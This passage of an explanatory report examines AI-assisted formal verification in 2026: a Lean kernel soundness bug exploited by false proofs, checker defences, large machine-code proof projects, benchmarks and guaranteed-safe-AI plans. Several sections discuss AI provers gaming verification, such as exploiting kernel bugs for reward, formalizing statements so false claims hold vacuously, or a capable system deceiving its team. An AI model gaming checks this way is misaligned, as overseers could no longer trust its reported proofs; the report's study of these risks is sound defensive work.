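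Lahiri reports that GPT-4's specifications were substantially sounder and more complete than GPT-3.5's, so better models probably write better specifications. Faithfulness therefore seems likely to keep improving quickly where a precise written original exists. For requirements that exist mainly in people's heads, the evidence comes from small benchmarks and mostly from older models, and does not justify assuming the same pace.

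## The 2026 bug in Lean's kernel and how far to trust a proof checker

A faithful formal statement is useful only if the checker rejects false proofs of it. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which dates back nearly a century. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

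### From a false disproof to a fix

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes how the bug was found and fixed. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. The reduction removed any doubt that the kernel was wrong, because the Collatz conjecture might really be false, but no valid proof of `False` can exist. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report and released it the same day.

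The bug was in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Lean users often define a type of object by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because trees appear inside a list. The kernel converts nested definitions into simpler ones, and in some cases the conversion dropped an expression before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid expression in a proof could go undetected.

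Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks such expressions before it passes a definition to the kernel. Someone had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. De Moura does not say when the bug entered the kernel, and the only affected proof he mentions is Kumar's.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Kumar had used a week-old version with its own, unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported. An up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

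### Why one false theorem is enough

A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, and a single failure makes every statement provable. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number *n* gives 0 = *n*, so all numbers are equal. Then *x* ≤ *y* for every *x* and *y*, so every list is in order, and any two counts are the same. The checker would therefore accept a proof that a program that always returns the empty list meets even the fully repaired sorting specification.

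The same thing happens with any contradiction. If *P* is true, then "*P* or *Q*" is true for any statement *Q*. If *P* is also false, *Q* must be the true part. A checker that accepts both *P* and its negation will therefore accept a proof of any *Q*. But a kernel with a soundness bug still correctly checks every proof that does not use the bug.

A proof checker can be unsound because of its logic or because of a mistake in the program that applies it. Lean's logic seems safe. Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates ordinary set theory into Lean's kind of logic, and translates a version of that logic into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also produce one in the extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades. De Moura classifies the July bug as a programming mistake.

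### Defences against a false proof

The first defence is to keep the kernel small, but Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains that Isabelle's developers build recursive definitions from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, so he understands why other developers put such definitions in the kernel. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

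The other defences are checks that a reader can run, and they answer the last three of Buzzard's four questions. One is whether the code compiles. A reader should rebuild it from source to find out, because a dishonest author can tamper with the files that Lean saves after a build. Buzzard recounts in his Xena post that his own machine ran out of memory when he first tried this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him a bigger one. He had put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run other commands during a build, including ones that delete files.

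Buzzard also asks whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Lean shows two blue ticks beside a finished theorem, but the ticks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is missing. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof. Normally the list contains nothing beyond three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. A missing proof appears as `sorryAx`, and an axiom the author invented appears under its own name. So the command exposes a file that assumes its main theorem as an axiom and then proves the theorem from that axiom in one line.

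A clean list of axioms doesn't rule out a trick with the statement. Authors can add their own notation to Lean, so a theorem can look like Fermat's and mean something else. A tool called comparator guards against this. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* explains, the reader writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator then works through these steps:

1. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
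2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, matches the trusted file.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

Comparator is much less useful when the submission supplies part of the statement. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to provide a statement *S* and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The person who set the challenge wants *S* to be simply "true" or "false", but a submission can define *S* as the Riemann hypothesis and prove the equivalence in one step. An AI system that writes both a specification and its proof has the same kind of freedom.

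Buzzard's remaining question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, and independent checkers are the main way to find out. The table shows why more than one check is necessary. It combines de Moura's postmortem with Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026), 28 July (Lean, 2026) and 21 August (Lean).

| Kernel fix | Who found the bug | A check that stops the false proof |
|---|---|---|
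| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, using GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Up-to-date nanoda |
| By 1 August, several bugs | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using a cybersecurity AI | nanoda |
| 21 August | – | Probably lean4lean, another checker |

Comparator on its own did not stop Kumar's proof, because it relied on the faulty kernel. The false proof behind the August fix also got past nanoda, because nanoda had a similar weakness. On 30 July Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. The bugs Selsam found are such cases, although Selsam was looking for them and nobody had relied on the false proofs.

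Independent checkers protect better against accidents than against attacks. An accidental error gets through only if all the checkers make the same mistake. An attacker needs just one usable bug in each checker and can sometimes exploit them all in a single proof, as Kumar did. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in any given checker. If the bugs are independent, the chance of fooling two checkers is 1%, and the chance of fooling four is 0.01%. Real checkers are less independent. For example, the part of lean4lean that handles these definitions is copied from the official kernel, so it had the July bug too.

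### Whether past experience understates the risk

Until 2026 people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean, but nearly all its users were trying to write real proofs. In 2023 someone on the Lean community forum described a way to make Lean accept an unchecked proof, and thought it was probably not a big issue because "we don't usually use Lean proofs in adversarial situations".

That record proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If *n* trials produce no failures, a standard rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If none of Mathlib's 285,000 theorems depends on a kernel bug, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 95,000, but only for proofs written the way people wrote Mathlib. Such proofs could never have triggered the July bug, so millions more of them would not have revealed it.

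AI systems change this because they are good at finding bugs, as the table shows, and because developers train provers by rewarding proofs that the kernel accepts. A prover that exploits a bug gets the same reward as one that finds a real proof. The incentive to exploit a bug is strongest when no real proof exists. An unsafe system can't meet a faithful specification, so a prover could "prove" that it does only by cheating. False proofs would then be most common for unsafe systems, where they do the most harm.

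So far this danger is hypothetical. Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. But a successful attempt would be hard to notice, and few provers have yet had a strong reason to try. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones and recommends always using comparator for them.

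### Repairs and verified checkers

Soundness bugs are usually easy to repair once someone finds them. The July bug took an hour to fix, and anyone can then run old proofs through the corrected kernel. A false proof has to pass every later version of every checker to remain undetected. Rechecking helps less if a company has already released a dangerous system because of the proof.

Developers can also prove that a checker is sound. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Breitner's checker, con-leche, now comes with Lean and is the first checker written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as facts about sets. `False` cannot be interpreted as a fact, so con-leche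 can never accept a proof of it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof about con-leche relies on the assumption that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs, as could the supporting code that runs alongside the program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

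Bugs outside the kernel are a real danger. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to show its blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The company had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The bug was in a function that cuts up text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

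The verification of lean4lean is also nearly complete. Its developer, Mario Carneiro, started this work long before the 2026 bugs, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that it had already exposed one soundness bug. De Moura thinks it would have exposed the July bug too, once the proof reached that kind of definition. In October he expected the verification to take a few more months.

The command `lake check --paranoid` now checks a project with the official kernel and four others. De Moura warns that the present method will not scale to the libraries of over a billion lines that some people are proposing. The largest project he mentions already has more than 50 million lines. Larger libraries will require checkers that recheck only what has changed.

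### Kernel bugs and unfaithful statements

Unfaithful statements are currently a much larger risk than kernel bugs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small test for both. The AI-written site applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but when AI agents compared the pages with the code, they found 13 statements on the pages that were stronger than what the files proved, and listed another 20 smaller discrepancies to deal with later. This is one unusual website, and AI did the reading, so the numbers are weak evidence about error rates elsewhere. They are consistent with the missing main theorems in OpenAI's release, though. By contrast, all the false proofs described above came from people who were looking for bugs or showing that one existed.

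Fixing a kernel bug protects every proof checked afterwards, whereas correcting a statement usually helps only the people who use it, and the next project has a new statement to get right.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety proof has a 5% chance of resting on an unfaithful statement and a 0.1% chance of exploiting a bug in the checkers. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one problem is 1 − 0.95 × 0.999, or about 5.1%. A perfect checker would reduce this to 5%, while halving the chance of an unfaithful statement would reduce it to about 2.6%. Running several checkers takes minutes of computing for most projects, so a team should always do it and spend its experts' time on the statement. This division of effort could change if the prover is a highly capable system with a reason to deceive the team, because the 0.1% would then be a guess about how well that system can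 find bugs.

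## Machine-written proofs for 123 software libraries

Before AI could help, people wrote proofs only about a few small programs in which a mistake would be very expensive.

### What verified software used to cost

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices every other program can use. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires, for every input. The proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the 20 person-years come to $2 million, or $230 per line of C. Tolmach and Klaus add that the specification took years of expert work "before a single proof mattered".

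Another early success was CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates to 2005. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that each construct of the language translates correctly, then extended the result to whole programs by induction. For example, if *a* and *b* both translate correctly, so does "do *a*, then *b*". In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The errors they found in CompCert were all in parts the proof did not cover.

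DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In one exercise, professional hackers started with control of one compartment of the computer on an unmanned helicopter. Much of the helicopter's software had no proof, but the hackers could not break out of the compartment to interfere with the flight, because the verified seL4 kernel kept the compartments apart.

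### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published results on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

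Nobody had to invent a specification for each library, because the project started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one part of the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. For an entry point *P*, the property to prove is roughly:

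For every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P*(*x*) exits normally.

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors such as reading past the end of a block of memory, and failed assertions. An assertion is a check in the code for a condition that should always hold. Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. For example, if a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input, proving that the test never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original.

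Testing alone could never establish such a property. There are 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible eight-byte inputs. A thousand computers, each testing 10,000 inputs a second, would need about 58,000 years to try them all. Fuzzers do better because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they still leave almost every input untried.

This choice of property also avoids most of the difficulty of writing faithful statements. All 239 entry points share one definition of a normal exit, so experts can check it once, and the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided which parts of each library to test.

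### Why the proofs concern machine code

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple set of instructions. Proving a fact about C source code requires a formal description of C and either trusting the compiler or verifying it, as CompCert's developers did. A proof about the compiled program does not rely on the compiler being correct. The approach also works for any programming language and for existing libraries without modification.

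The drawback is a much longer proof. A single C expression such as `buf[i]`, which reads item *i* of a block of memory, becomes several instructions that calculate an address and load the value stored there. The proof must show that the address is inside the block every time the load runs. In a loop, this usually requires an invariant, a fact that holds on every pass. For a block of *n* items, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, the invariant might be that *i* is never negative and is less than *n* whenever the read happens.

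Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Keles mentions a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), perhaps because that figure includes work Claude discarded. The table compares seL4 with a typical program from the study.

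| Program | Size | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line of C |
| Typical compiled program | 18,000 instructions | about 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

The proof for a typical program is three times as long as seL4's, although it establishes much less. Part of the typical proof covers supporting code that the compiler includes in the program, such as memory allocation routines.

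Proof length matters less than it used to, because Rocq's kernel checks the proofs and people do not have to read them. Comparing the time people spent is fairer than extrapolating from the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, at which 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. Anthropic's report has fifteen authors. Even if all of them had worked full-time for six weeks, they would have spent less than two person-years on 239 theorems, compared with 20 for seL4's single, much stronger result. That estimate excludes computing costs and any tools the team had built beforehand.

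### Bugs and patches

Trying to prove code correct can reveal bugs. Suppose the loop above runs while *i* ≤ *n* instead of *i* < *n*. On its last pass, it reads one item too far. No true invariant can rule out that read, so the proof gets stuck at the faulty instruction, and someone who investigates why finds the bug.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These fixes may be the study's most immediately useful result, since they help users on any processor.

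When Claude patched a library and then proved that it never crashes, the theorem is about the patched version. A program that rejects every input never crashes, so a patch could satisfy the specification by disabling a troublesome feature. The proof wouldn't reveal this, though the library's ordinary tests should catch a crude patch of this kind.

A team can also check its specification by planting a bug, much as Lahiri's method alters correct outputs. If the prover still produces a proof that the kernel accepts, either the specification does not cover that bug or something in the trusted base is broken.

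Other projects have found bugs in the same way without proving anything about a compiled program. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how agents translated parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. With 16% of CPython covered, the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

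### What the 239 theorems leave out

Each theorem covers one entry point, so other functions in the same library can still crash. The figure of 239 counts only successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, along with proofs for targets that needed no changes to the code.

The theorems describe single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of RISC-V and Linux. They do not cover errors caused by interference between threads, or hardware faults. They also assume static linking, so each program carries its own copy of the supporting code. Most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, so the machine code they run differs from the code in the proofs. A bug that Claude's proof rules out in the C source is probably absent from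 their version too, but the theorem does not establish that.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a login check could accept every password without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, so proving that no such failure occurs does not rule out most of them.

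The October study went further in two cases. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is a better test than the earlier zlib result, in which Claude rewrote the library in Lean, because the code and a written specification already existed.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how CPython behaves. When the team compared the interpreter with real CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases. These differences show how a valid proof can rely on a description that departs slightly from the software's actual behavior.

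### Proofs for phones and ordinary computers

Two results within three weeks of the study dealt with more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof in Lean about a complete run of a 64-bit x86 program that uses glibc. Zellic, a security company, began the project with V12 in mid-September.

The routine `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, shows why x86 is harder. In the C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, it compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, because programmers optimised it by hand for speed. glibc also executes about ten times as many different instructions before the program itself starts.

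Zellic's theorem assumes one specific processor model and that Linux never refuses the program memory. The program is still single-threaded and statically linked. It may also crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, and the theorem guarantees a specified ending only if it gets past that stage. Zellic has shown that such proofs are possible on x86, but at the end of October it had nothing comparable to 123 libraries.

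Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the software behind the messaging app Signal, at the level of machine code for the ARM processors that most phones use. The proofs cover properties that matter to users, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after keys are stolen. A login check that accepted every password would fail a specification of this sort.

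AlphaProof Code's division of work fits the evidence on faithfulness. An agent writes the specification with human guidance, and people approve it. Other agents then search for proofs by themselves, and Lean's kernel checks each proof against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the figure at "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that nobody has proved correct. At a minute per line, one expert could read those 26,000 lines in 433 hours, or about eleven working weeks.

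These theorems are also limited in scope. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

### Whether the model is the program

Three weeks before the October study, Tolmach and Klaus argued that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They were responding to Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who had asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accepted that the bugs were real but denied that such a run shows the code is correct. When an AI reads a program and writes a Lean version, the proofs apply to the AI's interpretation of the program, which might leave out an error path.

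Their best example comes from a benchmark called SysMoBench, in which Claude had to write a formal model of the part of the Etcd database that keeps copies of data consistent. Etcd uses a published algorithm called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, the formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual program.

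Verifying compiled programs largely answers this objection, because the theorem is about the exact bytes that the processor runs, and no AI has to translate each program into Lean or Rocq. The proofs still rely on models of the processor and of Linux, but every proof on that platform uses the same models, so it is worth testing them thoroughly against real machines. Keles agrees that this is progress but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since both models are large and need validation.

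The objection about specifications still holds. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI had to formalize a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number, which made the assumption impossible and the false claim vacuously true. They also cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. No-crash theorems avoid this danger because their specification hardly changes from one program to the next, but the danger remains for theorems about what a particular program is meant to do.

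### Benchmarks for verified code

In a benchmark for verified code, an AI system may have to write the specification, the program, the proof, or some combination. Benchmarks that score these parts separately can show which ones AI does well.

VERINA, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores models on code, specifications and proofs. The best model in its first tests, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks and sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, but valid proofs for only 3.6%. CLEVER, another benchmark, came out the same year, and at its release no system completed more than one of its 161 problems from start to finish.

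*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports much higher CLEVER scores for Claude Code, which can run Lean, read the errors and try again. The table lists each task separately. The vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, supplies the specification and requires a program with a proof, so it has no score for specifications.

| Benchmark | Specification | Program and proof, for a given specification |
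|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, Claude Code | 98.8% judged valid, 81.3% by the benchmark's own scoring | 87.5% |
| Vericoding, in Dafny | supplied | 82% |
| Vericoding, in Verus | supplied | 44% |
| Vericoding, in Lean | supplied | 27% |

The three vericoding scores differ mainly because of the languages. Dafny and Verus pass many small proof steps to an automatic solver, while a system working in Lean has to supply more of the proof itself.

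The two specification scores for CLEVER deserve more attention than the headline figure. The lower score uses the benchmark's own scoring, which requires a formal proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to a reference version, and covers only the part of the benchmark without errors. The higher score accepts specifications that are "arguably valid". The 17.5-point gap probably includes both good specifications that are hard to prove equivalent and specifications that differ from the reference in a way that might matter. The paper also reports 98.1% for the whole process, but only for self-consistent entries, so that figure can't be combined with the others.

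The best series for measuring the rate of progress is in Dafny. The vericoding team reported that the success rate for verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. In log-odds, that is a rise from 0.75 to 3.18, or 0.20 a month. PutnamBench scores rose by 0.38 a month between July 2024 and September 2025, so proofs about programs improved about half as fast by this measure. The comparison is rough because the Dafny series has only two points and started from a much higher score.

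Scores were lower on harder tasks. VeriBench requires a model to turn a short piece of Python into a complete Lean file containing the program, its tests, its theorems and their proofs. According to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced files that compiled for only 12.5% of the tasks, and a file that compiles can still be incorrect.

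All of these tasks are small. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* describes the Lean collections as mostly single functions with specifications already written. It uses the term "prover-limited zone" for tasks where a program passes its tests but no system finds a proof within the budget. A team that requires a proof before release would have to hold back these programs even if they were correct.

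### How far mathematical skill has carried over

AI's ability to write proofs has carried over very well from mathematics to software. Claude finished its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, and by late October its proofs about software totaled nearly 14 times that length. Proofs about programs consist mostly of routine cases, which suits agents working in parallel. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, which predates the October study, AI systems translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the AI then finished the rest. Theorem had expected the whole job to take a person about three months.

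Human experts still contributed to the larger projects, though their role has shrunk. In Galois' earlier trial, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code completed many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project throughout. Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety check in the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, a speed-up of four or five times, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. In Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a blockchain developer estimated in mid-2026 that agents would cut one of its proofs from four person-weeks to less than one.

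These savings are much smaller than those in the October study. In the smaller projects, an expert had to work out what to prove and how to organise the proof, and faster proof search does not reduce the time this takes. Anthropic and Theorem could spread such work over 239 similar theorems.

Skill at proving has therefore transferred best to programs whose intended behavior was already specified, as it was by fuzz tests, RFC 1950 and the published design of Signal's protocol. Keles doubts that anyone can write such specifications for user-facing software. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. He would have developers name the properties they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software".

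## Guaranteed safe AI and the objections to it

One family of safety plans would go well beyond proofs about software, to proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described what its members share. Its main argument is that testing finds only some failures. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. ARIA, the British research agency that employed Dalrymple, funded an attempt to build what the paper proposed.

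### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and outsiders can audit that evidence.

The guarantee can be a probability. If *A* is the AI, *W* the world model and *S* the specification, the verifier shows that

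P(*S* holds when *A* acts in *W*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest acceptable chance of harm. A full proof has *δ* = 0.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee from even a full proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the system stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, this bound falls to 59% over a year.

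Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
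| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
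| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every case |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | The same, starting with the likeliest failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

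Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Claude's no-crash proofs would count as level 9 for the verifier but only about level 3 for the specification.

### A controller for a power grid

The paper's most detailed application is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and its world model covers other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions hold, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't.

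A power grid could use the same design. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI controls the flow on a power line that overheats above 100 megawatts (MW). Every minute it can cut the flow by up to 10 MW. The world model is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *d*ₜ − *u*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ is the flow in minute *t*, *u*ₜ is the AI's cut and *d*ₜ is the change in demand. The model does not try to predict demand. It assumes only that *d*ₜ is between −5 and 5 MW. The specification is that *x*ₜ never exceeds 100.

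The verifier allows the AI's proposed cut only if *x*ₜ + 5 − *u*ₜ ≤ 100. Otherwise a backup controller cuts 10 MW. If the flow is at most 100 MW now, any cut the verifier allows keeps it at or below 100 MW in the next minute, and the backup brings it to at most 100 + 5 − 10 = 95 MW. By induction, a flow that starts within the limit stays there.

This proof does not depend on how the AI chooses its cuts, so the AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands. But a controller that always cuts 10 MW also meets the specification, and it would soon leave customers without power. If a neighbouring line fails and 20 MW shifts onto this one within a minute, the assumption about *d*ₜ is false and the proof no longer applies.

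### Provably safe hardware and code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a more radical proposal, that critical hardware should check a proof before it acts, under what it calls a "provable contract". A graphics chip would run software only with a proof that the software meets the chip's specification, and a DNA synthesizer would fill an order only with a proof of safety. Terrorists who used AI to design a virus, make it and spread it by drone would then face a barrier at every stage.

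Tegmark and Omohundro expect most powerful AI systems in use would not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. People would stay in charge of the specifications, and AI would help them find omissions. AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

They call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue partly from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a proof can be far too long to use. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so a proof that went through them one by one could never be finished.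 They also say that no AI can fake safety by proving a false theorem, but the July 2026 bug in Lean's kernel showed that a checker can accept an invalid proof.

### The dates these plans relied on

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in September 2023 that AI could not yet do everything they needed, but wrote that "trends suggest that it soon will". They wanted protection against AGI and cited forecasts that it would arrive in 2027 or 2032, so AI would have to gain these abilities within four to nine years. They also worried that an AI might need AGI-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the protection could come too late.

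Dalrymple and colleagues described how to train an expert-level prover. One model translates published mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. A statement counts as a correct translation if the prover succeeds and the result helps prove other statements, as the original does. The second condition helps filter out empty statements. They write that a full version may be possible "in the coming years". They also hope that language models will write world models as programs and suggest specifications, but give no date for either.

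In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. They thought that by then an AI tool might also be able to write, in an afternoon, a verified industrial control program that would have taken a team a year in 2024.

| Work left to AI | Implied date | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
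| Prove programs correct | Before AGI, so by 2027 or 2032 | Done for crashes in parts of 123 libraries |
| Formalize the mathematical literature | "Coming years" | Done for several very large proofs |
| Prove theorems at PhD level | Mid-2026 | Done |
| Replace the world's flawed software with verified versions | From 2025, in an optimistic scenario | Not close |
| Write accurate world models and specifications | None | Models of existing programs matched the code about 46% of the time in one benchmark |

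Based on their forecast, Goldhaber and Omohundro recommended preparing for future AI tools rather than building large systems with the tools of 2024. Their 14 suggested projects include a library of reusable specifications, translators between formal languages, a formal model of mechanical engineering and a mechanical lock that nobody can pick.

In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of its co-authors that nobody would produce both a formally verified design for an unpickable lock and at least three copies of the lock by the end of 2026. At those odds, the co-author would expect to make money only if the chance of success was above 1/11, or about 9%. The co-author later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started.

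### Dickson's objections and the replies

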